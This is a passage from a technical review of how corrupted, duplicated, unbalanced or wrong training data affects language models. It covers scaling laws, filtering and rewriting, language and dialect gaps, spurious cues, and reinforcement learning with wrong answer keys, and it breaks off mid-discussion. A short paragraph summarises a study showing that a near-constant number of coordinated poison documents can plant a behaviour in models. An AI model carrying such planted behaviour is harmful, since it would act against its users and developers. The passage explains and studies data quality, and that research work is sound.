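The data's value depends on quality through the exponent $g/b$, as the derivation in Subramanyam and colleagues' appendix also shows. For language modelling $g/b$ is about 1, so the value falls in proportion to quality. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude from $g$ alone, which is well below 1 in both tasks, that the value falls less than proportionally, but this holds only for translation. On unseen text from outside the training distribution, $g/b$ for the language models was 0.86, so the value fell slightly more slowly than quality.

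An exponent of 1 means the dataset is worth exactly as much as its uncorrupted samples alone. On balance, the model learned nothing from the corrupted samples, even though half the tokens in each were still correct. In translation, a corrupted pair was worth about a quarter of a clean one at $Q$ = 0.5. Subramanyam and colleagues suggest that the type of noise explains the difference, since padding hides information while random tokens give the model false information about which words go together.

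They also argue that the classical factor for flipped labels, $(2Q-1)^2$ in terms of $Q$, is close to $Q^2$. But at $Q = 0.8$ the factor is 0.36, while $Q^2$ is 0.64, and near $Q = 1$ the factor behaves more like $Q^4$. Flipped yes/no labels are therefore much more harmful than random tokens at the same η.

### Where the law fits poorly

At 10 billion tokens, the law underestimates the harm from noise. Cutting $Q$ from 1 to 0.5 raised the measured loss by 0.087, while the fitted law gives an increase of 0.050. A curve drawn through the losses of the three clean runs gives a direct estimate of how much clean data would match each noisy run. At 100 million and 1 billion tokens, the half-corrupted dataset was worth about half its size in clean data. At 10 billion, it was worth only about 3.4 billion clean tokens. The 5 billion tokens in untouched samples would have given a lower loss alone,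 so the corrupted samples were doing harm at that size.

In translation, the law instead overestimates the increase. At the largest size, the fit gives about 0.16, but the measured increase was 0.11. The batch size also doubled for those runs, which may explain some of the difference. In both tasks, a single value of $g$ for all dataset sizes is only an approximation, and three sizes aren't enough to show what should replace it.

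Each task used a single model size, so the fitted $E$ includes $A/N^a$, which cannot be estimated separately from these runs. For language modelling, the fitted $E$ is 3.44, mostly because the model is small. The paper's claim that better data can make up for a smaller model therefore depends on the assumed form of the law.

Nobody can count the corrupted share of real web pages exactly. Subramanyam and colleagues define quality more broadly as $Q = e^{-\Delta}$, where Δ is a weighted sum of scores for problems such as noise, repetition and poor coverage. The weights have to come from judgement or preliminary experiments, so this $Q$ is partly fitted to the results it should explain.

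### When discarding data pays

Discarding suspicious examples can help or hurt, depending on how an example's value falls with quality. Suppose a corpus has $Q$ = 0.75, and a filter keeps 60% of it, raising $Q$ to 0.95. The filter has removed most of the bad examples and some good ones.

If value is proportional to $Q$, as in the language-modelling fit, the original corpus is worth $0.75D$ and the filtered one $0.6 \times 0.95\,D = 0.57D$, so filtering has made the dataset worse. Filtering still helps if the team has more raw text than it can train on, because each token of filtered text is worth 0.95 of a clean one instead of 0.75. The same amount of computation then gives 27% more effective data. Developers pretraining on web text often have this surplus, which is why they can discard most of what they crawl.

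For yes/no labels, the original dataset is worth $(2 \times 0.75 - 1)^2 D = 0.25D$, and the filtered one is worth $0.6 \times 0.9^2\,D$, or about $0.49D$. The filter nearly doubles the value of the data without adding any examples. Cleaning labels is therefore worthwhile even when data is scarce, whereas removing random garbage from text mainly saves computing time, at least at the sizes where the proportional rule holds.

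Filtering also requires the noise to be concentrated in part of the data. If every label has a 20% chance of being wrong, no subset is better than the rest, and the data keeps 36% of its value. If half the annotators are perfect and the other half are wrong 40% of the time, the overall error rate η is also 20%, but dropping the bad annotators' labels keeps 50% of the value.

### Cleaning real web text

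In all the runs above, researchers added the noise themselves. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, tested cleaning on real web text. They built QualityPajama, a set of 23 datasets drawn from about 3 trillion tokens of English web pages, and trained over 2,000 models on them. Fourteen come from filters, and nine from rewriting by a language model. They fitted a separate Chinchilla-type scaling law to each dataset.

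They first filtered pages by perplexity, then removed offensive pages, and then removed pages with placeholder text or stray code. They also grouped pages by average sentence length and by PageRank, a score based on how many other pages link to a page. Where pages were copies or near-copies of each other, they kept only the one with the lowest perplexity.

Ardalani and colleagues found that cleaning shifted all the constants in the scaling law, including the exponents, so it did more than change the effective amount of data, which would have altered only $B$. When the exponent for model size or data size rose, which lowers loss at large scale, the matching coefficient usually rose too, which raises loss. The coefficients differed so much between datasets that they could outweigh the exponents even at the scale of today's largest runs.

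The exponents also affect how to spend a computing budget. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so a team with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. The loss is lowest when $N$ grows in proportion to the budget raised to the power $b/(a+b)$ and $D$ in proportion to the budget raised to $a/(a+b)$. The exponent for $N$ was 0.477 after the perplexity filter alone and 0.299 after the removal of offensive pages. With a hundred times the budget, a team should therefore train a model 9 times as large on 11 times as much text if it uses the first dataset, and a model 4 times as large on 25 times as much text if it uses the second. At the budget of the largest current runs, the best number of parameters varied by up to a factor of 14 between datasets.

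The ranking of the filters changed with scale, with the text used for testing, and with whether computing power, data or model size was the limited resource. Across test sets ranging from legal opinions to Wikipedia, the rankings of the filtered datasets by each fitted constant had average correlations of only 0.32 to 0.46. Pages with high PageRank scores made better training data than pages with low scores, but training only on the high scorers was no better than skipping the PageRank filter.

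Deduplication produced the largest reported gain. Removing exact copies left 83% of the data, but the fitted curves imply that this cut the computing power needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 100. Removing near-copies as well raised that factor to about 300.

These savings are much less certain than the general finding. The filtered-data runs went up to 8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, but the curves are extrapolated to the scale of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The result depends heavily on $E$, which is hard to estimate from small runs. Ardalani and colleagues report that 59% of their standard fits gave an $E$ close to zero, which would mean that a large enough model could predict text almost perfectly. The fit for exact deduplication has an $E$ of 0.05, compared with 0.50 for the dataset before that step, and this difference alone would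 make deduplication look much better at very large scale.

Refitting the laws with a penalty that keeps $E$ near a plausible value cut the share of fits with near-zero $E$ to 3.3%, and the datasets still had clearly different constants. So the shifts seem real, but their size and sometimes their direction are uncertain. For example, exact deduplication lowers $b$ from 0.171 to 0.156 in the paper's main results, but raises it from 0.195 to 0.209 in an appendix. Even with the improved method, the average uncertainty in a predicted loss was 45% of its value.

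### Rewriting instead of removing

A filter that removes a messy page also discards its useful content. Rewriting is meant to keep that content by having a language model produce a cleaner version of the page. Ardalani and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model turn pages into encyclopedia-style articles, question-and-answer lists or textbook chapters. They then mixed the results with the original text at different synthetic ratios $m$, the number of generated tokens per real token. Training on mixtures with $m$ of about 0.5 or 2 gave lower loss than training on natural or rewritten text alone, and the best ratio changed with the computing budget.

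Ardalani and colleagues measured only loss. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, measured accuracy as well, with 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. Another language model had scored the web pages for educational quality from 0 to 5, and they used pages scoring 4 or 5 as high-quality text and pages scoring 0 or 1 as low-quality text. A 1-billion-parameter model then rewrote pages as step-by-step tutorials. The average scores, out of 100, were:

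| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Low-quality web text | 8.83 |
| Low-quality web text, half of it rewritten ($m$ = 1) | 9.63 |
| High-quality web text | 11.82 |
| Rewritten high-quality text only | 12.32 |
| High-quality text plus rewritten low-quality text ($m$ = 1) | 12.99 |
| High-quality text plus rewritten high-quality text ($m$ = 1) | 14.30 |

The scores are low because the models are small and barely trained by current standards. Filtering raised the score by 3 points, while rewriting half of the bad text raised it by less than 1. Rewriting worked much better when the rewritten text was mixed with good text. Replacing half of the high-quality text with rewritten low-quality text raised the score by 1.2 points, so rewriting can extend the supply of usable text when good pages are scarce.

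Some of that gain may come from the format rather than from better data, because training on questions and answers is very similar to taking the tests. Rewriting text as tables with questions raised the score on one reading-comprehension test by 18.7 points compared with DCLM, a well-filtered collection of web text. But on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the same format scored 7.66 and DCLM scored 9.25. Adding natural text restored much of the lost ability, which helps explain why mixtures did best. With other ratios, the advantage over DCLM held for $m$ from about 0.1 to 9 and was largest between 1.5 and 4.

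Neater text wasn't always more useful. Niklaus and colleagues compared two rewriting models of the same size, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2, on writing mathematics problems. All of Qwen 3's samples had a separate problem and solution, whereas only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Yet across four formats, SmolLM2's text led to a higher average score, 16.55 against 14.49 for Qwen 3's. In a larger sample of 10,000 outputs, more than 7,600 of Qwen 3's began with the same word. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to this repetitiveness, although SmolLM2 had also been trained on rewriting tasks.

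Rewriting improves a page's writing but does little to correct false statements, because the prompts ask for the same content in a clearer form. Those statements will usually remain and read slightly more fluently. Training a model repeatedly on its own output does further damage, although the rewriting here started from human-written pages each time.

### Judging a remedy in small experiments

Filtering, deduplication and rewriting are the baseline that any other remedy has to beat. Almost all tests of remedies use small models, and the evidence on scaling suggests that such tests can mislead in several ways.

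How much cleaning improves the loss depends on the size of the training run. In Subramanyam and colleagues' language models, halving $Q$ raised the loss by 0.30 with 100 million tokens, 0.13 with 1 billion and 0.09 with 10 billion. Completely removing the noise would therefore have lowered the loss more than three times as much in the smallest runs as in the largest. But it would have recovered a larger share of the data's value in the largest runs, where the noise had removed about two thirds of that value rather than half. Reporting how much extra clean data would give the same improvement makes results at different scales easier to compare.

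Small gains are also hard to detect in large runs. Under the fitted law, a remedy equivalent to 20% more data lowers the loss by about 0.027 at 1 billion tokens and 0.011 at 10 billion. Repeated runs of the same setting differed by up to about 0.01 at both sizes, so a single pair of runs could miss the gain at 10 billion tokens or show a false one.

Training settings can hide or exaggerate the effect of noisy data. Subramanyam and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with other learning rates. They estimated $g$ at about 0.39 for two reasonable settings, but 0.04 for a very low learning rate and 0.18 for an unstable, high one. At the very low rate, the models learned too little for data quality to make a visible difference, so anyone who used that rate would have concluded that noise hardly matters.

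*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) identifies a related problem with the standard way to compare data recipes, which is to train a small model on each recipe with identical settings. Different data may need different settings, and developers tune those settings before a full-scale run, so a fair comparison would tune them separately for each recipe. Because this takes a lot of compute, the paper recommends lowering the learning rate in the small runs instead. In tests on 23 recipes, the resulting comparisons agreed much better with those from large, fully tuned runs. The results on $g$ suggest that there is a limit to how far the learning rate should be lowered.

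Even a well-run small experiment can favor the wrong data source. Niklaus and colleagues tested rewriting models of different sizes as sources of training text. When they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on the output, text from a 1-billion-parameter rewriter scored 15.31 and text from a 12-billion-parameter rewriter scored 14.68. When they trained a 6.2-billion-parameter model, the order reversed, with scores of 16.85 and 17.06. Scores varied randomly between runs by 0.16 to 0.49 points, so the 0.21-point difference at the larger size could be chance. The small experiment would be enough to rule out a 270-million-parameter rewriter, which did badly at every size of trained model, but not to choose between the two larger rewriters.

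The comparison group matters as much as the scale. Adding generated examples to a noisy dataset also makes the model train for longer. To separate the two effects, a study needs a control with the same number of extra real examples, or with enough extra passes over the original data to match the added training. A second control should use the same budget to clean the data. Cleaning can be a low-compute alternative to a remedy that needs a new generator or a second sensor, since Niklaus and colleagues' least compute-intensive rewriting run took 8 days on a single graphics processor.

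## Consistent errors and unbalanced coverage

Filtering and extra text both work reasonably well against random noise, but they help much less when the errors are consistent with one another. Filtering also cannot add text about a subject that the corpus barely covers.

### Counting votes

Suppose 100 web pages give the year in which a bridge opened. Sixty give the right year, and the other 40 each give a different wrong year. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the right year a probability of 60% and each wrong year 1%, so its most likely answer is correct. Now suppose there are 60 correct pages and 70 that repeat one wrong year, perhaps because they copied it from the same guidebook. The right year then gets 60/130, or 46%, and the wrong one gets 54%, so the model's most likely answer is wrong.

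The noise fraction η rose from 0.40 to 0.54, but that alone didn't change the answer. If the 70 pages had named 70 different years, the right one would still have had 46%, against less than 1% for any rival. What matters is how many of the wrong pages agree. If the most common wrong answer makes up a share $s$ of all the wrong ones, the right answer stays ahead as long as

$$1-\eta > \eta s, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \eta < \frac{1}{1+s}.$$

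When all the errors are the same, as with flipped yes/no labels, $s = 1$ and the limit is one half. If the most common error makes up a tenth of the errors, the limit rises to 0.91. Scattered errors still do some harm because many chatbots sample their answers instead of always giving the most likely one. Such a model would name a wrong year 40% of the time in the first case.

Collecting ten times as many pages in the same proportions fixes neither consistent errors nor unbalanced coverage. Counting only independent sources would help, but a model can't detect which sources copied from others. Manoj and colleagues tested agreement between reports as a check for errors in a simulated scientific literature where 15% of values were wrong. Flagging values that disagreed with other reports on the same material caught 58% of the errors overall and 86% for materials with more than ten reports, but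 it couldn't work for materials with only one or two. Because copied errors can mislead this check, they suggest tracing citations and treating a number as one source even if ten later papers quote it. Web pages rarely cite their sources clearly enough for this. Deduplication removes word-for-word copies of a false claim, but not reworded ones.

### Right and wrong solutions in the same corpus

A neural network that learns how arithmetic works might favor the correct answer to a problem even when right and wrong answers are equally common in its training data. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small transformers from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions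 contained random errors in one corpus and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other.

For each problem, Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with that of every wrong solution the error generator could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}$$

Here $c$ is the probability of the correct solution, and $w_1$ to $w_k$ are the probabilities of the $k$ possible wrong ones. A model that only reproduces frequencies scores exactly 50%. The results below are in percent, and the last column shows an older measure, the share of problems on which the correct solution beat the one wrong solution in the corpus.

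| Parameters | Share against random errors | Share against one false rule | Older measure, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 43.5 | 71.7 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 45.8 | 84.1 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 46.4 | 89.2 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 48.8 | 87.4 |

The largest model, with 86 million parameters, modestly preferred correct solutions when the errors were random, giving them 59.0% of the probability, but had no preference when the errors followed a consistent false rule (48.8%). The false solutions were slightly shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability, so the 48.8% doesn't show a preference for false solutions. Among problems where both solutions were the same length, the correct one got 49.3%.

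The smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions. Their very low scores against random errors are partly an artifact, since small models spread probability over wrong solutions that never appeared in training. On a related corpus with no errors, a 3.5-million-parameter model gave the correct solution only 64.1% probability, compared with 99.7% for the 86-million-parameter model. In a second corpus, where problems didn't come in matched pairs, a preference appeared at 12 million parameters, so the size at which the preference starts isn't well established.

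An earlier version of the paper reported a much stronger effect at every size because it relied on the older measure, which has the flaw shown in the bridge example. With about 12 possible wrong solutions per problem, a model that only counts votes gives the correct one 50% and each wrong one about 4%, so the correct solution wins every comparison even though the model has no preference for it. In that version, Krestnikov also argued that models favor whichever set of answers is easier to compress. His main evidence was that the older measure rose from 47% to 79% when the corpus used two false rules instead of one. The corrected share was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two, and he withdrew the argument.

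Spreading errors across different wrong answers still affects accuracy, even if it doesn't explain preference. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote their own solutions to 500 test problems, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right and those trained with the false rule got 35.5%, at the same noise fraction of one half.

The effect of frequency also differed between random and consistent errors. With four random wrong solutions for every correct one, the correct solution received 36.1% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the solutions. But when 60% of the solutions followed a false rule, the models rated the false solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs. When 80% followed the false rule, they did so in 90% of pairs.

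Larger models didn't do much better. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against one false rule. Krestnikov also tried errors that looked varied but followed a pattern, in which the last digit of one number in the problem determined the wrong answer. The correct share then fell to between 43% and 45%. The models may have moved towards the false answers or only become less sure of the correct ones, and the saved data isn't enough to tell which.

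Models don't accept every consistent error equally, and it isn't clear which features of a false rule decide this. When a false rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, the correct solution still had the larger share, 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Consistent errors did persist in ordinary text, though. When half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs had names swapped by a fixed scheme, with every "France" becoming "Japan", the models rated the true paragraph higher in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

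These models are tiny, and few real topics have as many wrong sources as right ones. The results are most relevant to obscure facts, where a few dozen copied pages can make up most of the sources.

Deliberately coordinated errors can do harm in much smaller proportions. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a nearly constant number of coordinated documents, rather than a fixed share of the corpus, could plant a behavior in models of very different sizes. Adding more ordinary text did little to dilute the effect, perhaps because such text rarely involves the planted pattern.

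### Small groups and average loss

Data can also mislead a model when every statement in it is true. Training lowers the average loss over all examples. If group $g$ supplies a share $\pi_g$ of them and has an average loss of $L_g$, the total is

$$L = \sum_g \pi_g L_g,$$

so a group with a tenth of the data counts for a tenth of the total. Suppose one group makes up 90% of the cases and gets correct answers 94% of the time, while the other makes up 10% and gets them 78% of the time. Average accuracy is then

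$$0.9 \times 94\% + 0.1 \times 78\% = 92.4\%.$$

The average doesn't show the 16-point gap, or that the smaller group gets wrong answers nearly four times as often. Optimizing the average also puts little weight on closing the gap, because raising the larger group's accuracy by one point improves the average as much as raising the smaller group's by nine. When a model has too few parameters to serve both groups well, training can improve the average by losing several points of accuracy in the smaller group to gain one in the larger group.

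Even a model with plenty of capacity has less text from the smaller group to learn from. With the Chinchilla law's exponent of 0.28, a ninth of the text makes the data term of the loss about 1.85 times as large. This assumes that nothing learned from the larger group carries over to the smaller one, though in practice much of it does. This part of the gap shrinks as the corpus grows, even if the proportions stay the same.

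The gap doesn't shrink when the input doesn't reveal which group it comes from, because the model must then give everyone the same answer. If someone asks which side of the road people drive on without naming a country, a model trained mostly on American text will answer "the right". Adding more American and British text in the same proportions won't change that. The most common answer in the training text again determines the output, although every source is correct.

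Developers can give the smaller group's examples more weight in the loss, repeat them, or add new ones, possibly generated by GANs. With a weight of nine, the two groups in the example would count equally. But the weight also multiplies the effect of any errors in the smaller group's data, and the model trains repeatedly on the same few examples.

### Accuracy by language, dialect and region

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models on equivalent questions in English and 13 other languages, and measured how sure the models were of their answers. In English they all scored between 87.1% and 91.4%. Every model was less accurate in every other language, by 3.5 points on average. The loss was 1.6 to 2.6 points in languages such as German, Spanish and Chinese; 4.1 to 5.0 in Arabic, Hindi and Thai; 7.3 in Swahili; and 7.8 in Tamil. The models' confidence mostly fell by less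 than their accuracy, so users of those languages got more wrong answers with too little warning.

The accuracy gap between languages can vary widely from model to model. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, using translations checked by medical experts. On multiple-choice and logical-inference questions, average accuracy was 2 to 4 points lower than in English for German, Spanish and Portuguese, about 6 points lower for Japanese, Chinese and Thai, 15.4 points lower for Swahili and 28.9 points lower for Zulu. The five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, had gaps of only 1.9 to 5.5 points between the languages with the most data and the three with less (Thai, Swahili and Zulu).

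Average accuracy can hide large differences between languages. In the same test, the open models Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B had overall accuracies of 65.0% and 65.3%, but the gap between the two groups of languages was 26.8 points for Qwen and 9.7 for Gemma. A hospital in Durban would therefore have had good reason to prefer Gemma.

Some of the measured loss comes from the tests. When *HealMed* replaced machine translations with the experts' versions, accuracy rose or fell by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. Gaps of a few points on machine-translated tests should therefore be interpreted cautiously, but translation errors of this size can't explain a loss of 29 points.

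*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found a similar pattern in tests of language skill itself. Average accuracy rose with each step up in the amount of data available for a language. The best models scored almost 99% in the languages with the most data, while all models scored between 60% and 69% in those with the least, where guessing would give 50%. Base models also did better than their post-trained versions, especially in languages with little data.

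None of these tests measured how much text in each language the models had trained on. Languages also differ in script, grammar and how a tokenizer splits their words. Scarce text is probably the main cause of the gap, but the results for Thai, Japanese and Chinese suggest it isn't the only one.

The gap is also shrinking. In *M-GATE* (2026), average translation scores for languages with little data rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive model releases, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. Scores for languages with plenty of data rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they had little room to improve.

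The same problem appears on a smaller scale with dialects. Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, had native speakers and long-term residents of each region rewrite 400 questions from standard Vietnamese into six regional dialects. Across ten models, accuracy fell by an average of 2.8 points. It fell by 6.2 points in the dialect of the provinces around Huế and rose by 0.4 in the northern variety, which is closest to the written standard. The weakest model lost 9.2 points on the Huế dialect and GPT-4o lost 1.9. Not all of the drop is due to the models, since reviewers judged that 6.5% of the rewrites lost the original meaning and another 21.4% kept it only partly.

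Tran and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the rewritten questions, meaning how unpredictable they were to a small language model. It was on average 3.3 times as high for the Huế dialect as for standard Vietnamese, and slightly lower for the northern variety. Many developers filter web pages by perplexity to remove garbled text, and this would probably discard more of the dialects that models already handle worst.

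English has similar gaps. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English and rephrased them in other varieties. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, accuracy was 7 to 20 points lower in Singaporean and African American English. Counting only questions that a model first got right exaggerates the drop, because some of those answers were lucky guesses and the model would miss some of them after any rewording. Across all questions, the losses were smaller.

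Test sets, like training data, cover the world's regions unevenly. In *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts drawn from Wikipedia, models did worst on content about Africa and Asia. North American content makes up 78% of the benchmark, so these failures hardly affect the overall score. Most models did better on South America than on any other region outside the United States, which suggests that the amount of text about a place isn't the only thing that affects performance.

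### Rare facts

Some subjects have little text in any language. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested models on diagnosing patients with rare diseases. Eight small open models named the right disease first in about 40% of the more common cases, but in 5% or less of the ultra-rare ones. The small models' accuracy drops by a factor of eight or more when every patient counts equally, and by a factor of two to six when every disease does. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 18.6% on the ultra-rare cases, or 22.4% with step-by-step reasoning. A retrieval system, which searches for matching diseases, reached 25.6%, not clearly better than the largest models.

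A model that fails to answer a question about a rare fact may still have learned it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact and checked whether it could complete the fact or answer a question about it. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage. Two of these reversed the fact, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played. The model had to get all four right in most of its attempts.

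Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without step-by-step reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Reasoning before answering raised recall by 11.3 points for popular facts and 20.1 points for rare ones, which cut the gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

For the largest models, helping them retrieve a fact that Wikipedia already covers may do more than adding text about it. Smaller models still lack many of the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model failed to store 85% of them, and the 27-billion-parameter model 23%. Wikipedia is a favorable case, because developers tend to include it in training and its subjects are fairly prominent. A local custom or a little-used software library may not appear in the training data at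 all.

*Beyond Questions* (2026) found weaker recall when it measured how many of the known statements about a person, place or thing a model could produce. GPT-5.4 produced 24% for the least popular subjects and 39% for the most popular, but its statements about both were about as accurate, with 76% and 79% correct. Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model, produced 6% to 8% regardless of popularity.

### Misleading cues

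A dataset can cover every subject well and still contain only some combinations of features. If 95% of the cows in a photo collection stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand, a classifier that uses only the ground is right 95% of the time. Only the other 5% of photos train it to use the animal instead. A spurious correlation is a link like this between a feature and an answer, which holds in the data but not in general. All the photos are labelled correctly, so η is zero.

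In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced this effect in language models. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 21,600 statements linking pairs such as a city and its country, or a book and its author. Each kind of relation always came in its own grammatical pattern. When the test used the usual pattern, accuracy was 92% to 94%. With another relation's pattern, accuracy fell to between 40% and 51%, and the largest model did no better than the smallest.

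The models also relied on the pattern when the words no longer made sense. Replacing key words with their opposites left accuracy at 90% to 93%, as if a model had answered "France" when asked where Paris is *not* located. Accuracy dropped to between 13% and 24% when random words filled the same grammatical pattern, so the models weren't using grammar alone.

The experiment made this outcome likely. To keep the words from revealing the subject, Shaib and colleagues had every statement say only that one thing had some association with another. The grammatical pattern was therefore often the best clue to whether a statement about a city called for its country or its continent. The results show that models readily learn such a cue, and that going from 1 to 13 billion parameters doesn't prevent it, but not how often ordinary text contains cues this reliable. The paper's remedy is to vary the sentence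 patterns within each subject, which works like adding photos of cows on sand.

### Short, popular posts

Unbalanced data can also change how a model answers. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four existing models on posts from Twitter (now X), then fine-tuned them on general instructions. They defined junk in two ways. In the first comparison, junk posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, replies and shares, while control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had no likes, replies or shares. Each junk set in this comparison held only about 1.2 million tokens. In the second, a language model sorted posts by quality and marked sensational or superficial ones as junk.

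The researchers also mixed junk and control posts in several proportions for Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The table gives scores out of 100 for answering school science questions with step-by-step reasoning and for finding information in long texts.

| Share of junk | Science, short popular posts | Long texts, short popular posts | Science, low-quality posts | Long texts, low-quality posts |
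|---|---|---|---|---|
| No posts at all | 77.2 | 93.9 | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

With short popular posts, the science score fell steadily from 72.1 to 57.2 as the share of junk rose. Low-quality posts did almost no harm until they made up the whole dataset, so replacing a fifth of them with better posts was enough to protect the model. Even the long, unpopular posts in the first comparison lowered the science score by five points, so some of the damage came from training on posts of any kind.

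Popularity and length had separate effects. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, the model scored 16.6 points lower on science after training on junk posts than after training on control posts. The gap was 10.0 points when they selected by length alone. Length mattered more for long texts. Most failures on science questions occurred because the model answered immediately without reasoning, which accounted for 84% of failures after training on short popular posts. Training on posts of a sentence or two seems to have taught the model to reply just as briefly, whether or not the posts were true.

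They then tried to repair the model trained only on short popular posts. Further instruction tuning, with up to 50,000 examples and 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, helped more than continued pretraining on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. The best repaired models still scored 17.3 points below the original on science and 9 points below on long texts. Going by the table, they recovered about 3 of the 20 points lost on science and 14 of the 23 lost on long texts. After six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, the rate of skipped reasoning returned to about normal, but the damaged model's own criticism raised its error rate.

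The repair attempts used only 2.4 million tokens, while Llama 3 originally trained on trillions. More clean text, or examples chosen to teach reasoning, might have worked better. The detailed scores also come from one model, and the average effects across all four were smaller. The experiment is most relevant to developers who keep updating a finished model with recent posts, because a narrow batch of text at the end of training isn't balanced by the rest of the corpus.

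## Wrong answers in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Post-training uses far fewer examples than pretraining, and each includes an answer for the model to copy or reach. Many researchers long expected wrong answers to do little harm because image classifiers seemed to tolerate wrong labels well.

The best-known evidence comes from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), in which Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added randomly labelled images to a set of correctly labelled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a small network still recognized 91% of test digits after training on 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 of every 101 labels were right and η was 0.89. The network could still learn because the right digit remained the most common label, with 10.9% of the labels against 9.9%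 for each wrong digit. When Rolnick and colleagues skewed the random labels towards particular wrong digits, accuracy held up until the most common wrong digit was nearly as frequent as the right one.

But they added the noise on top of the clean examples, whereas an annotator who mislabels a fifth of a dataset leaves a fifth fewer clean examples. The network also needed more clean data as the noise grew. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50.

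In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) instead replaced labels in a dataset of fixed size. Their networks memorized every label, right or wrong, and the error on new images rose steadily with η. With entirely random labels, the networks still fitted the training images perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. So even the older evidence showed only that classifiers tolerate scattered errors when they have plenty of clean data.

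### Guessing and checking

In reinforcement learning the model doesn't copy the given answer. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, describe the method as guess-and-check. It works best for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used version, each step goes as follows:

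1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A checker compares each answer with the answer key, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

4. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one.

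Here std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change these probabilities.

The key enters only through the rewards. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and a model answers 12 three times, 15 four times and 10 once. The advantages then depend on the key like this:

| Answer key | Answers of 12 | Answers of 15 | Answer of 10 |
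|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (right) | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| 15 (wrong) | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 999 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the wrong key is 15, an answer the model sometimes gives, the model learns to repeat that mistake and avoid the right answer. If the key is 999, which the model never gives, all answers fail equally and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of wrong key active and the second inactive. In supervised training, every wrong label affects the model, however unlikely the model was to produce it.

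### Answer keys that share the model's mistakes

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba, with answer keys that were supposedly all wrong. They had built the keys from the model's own wrong answers. They reported that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model scored within 5% of the same model trained with correct keys.

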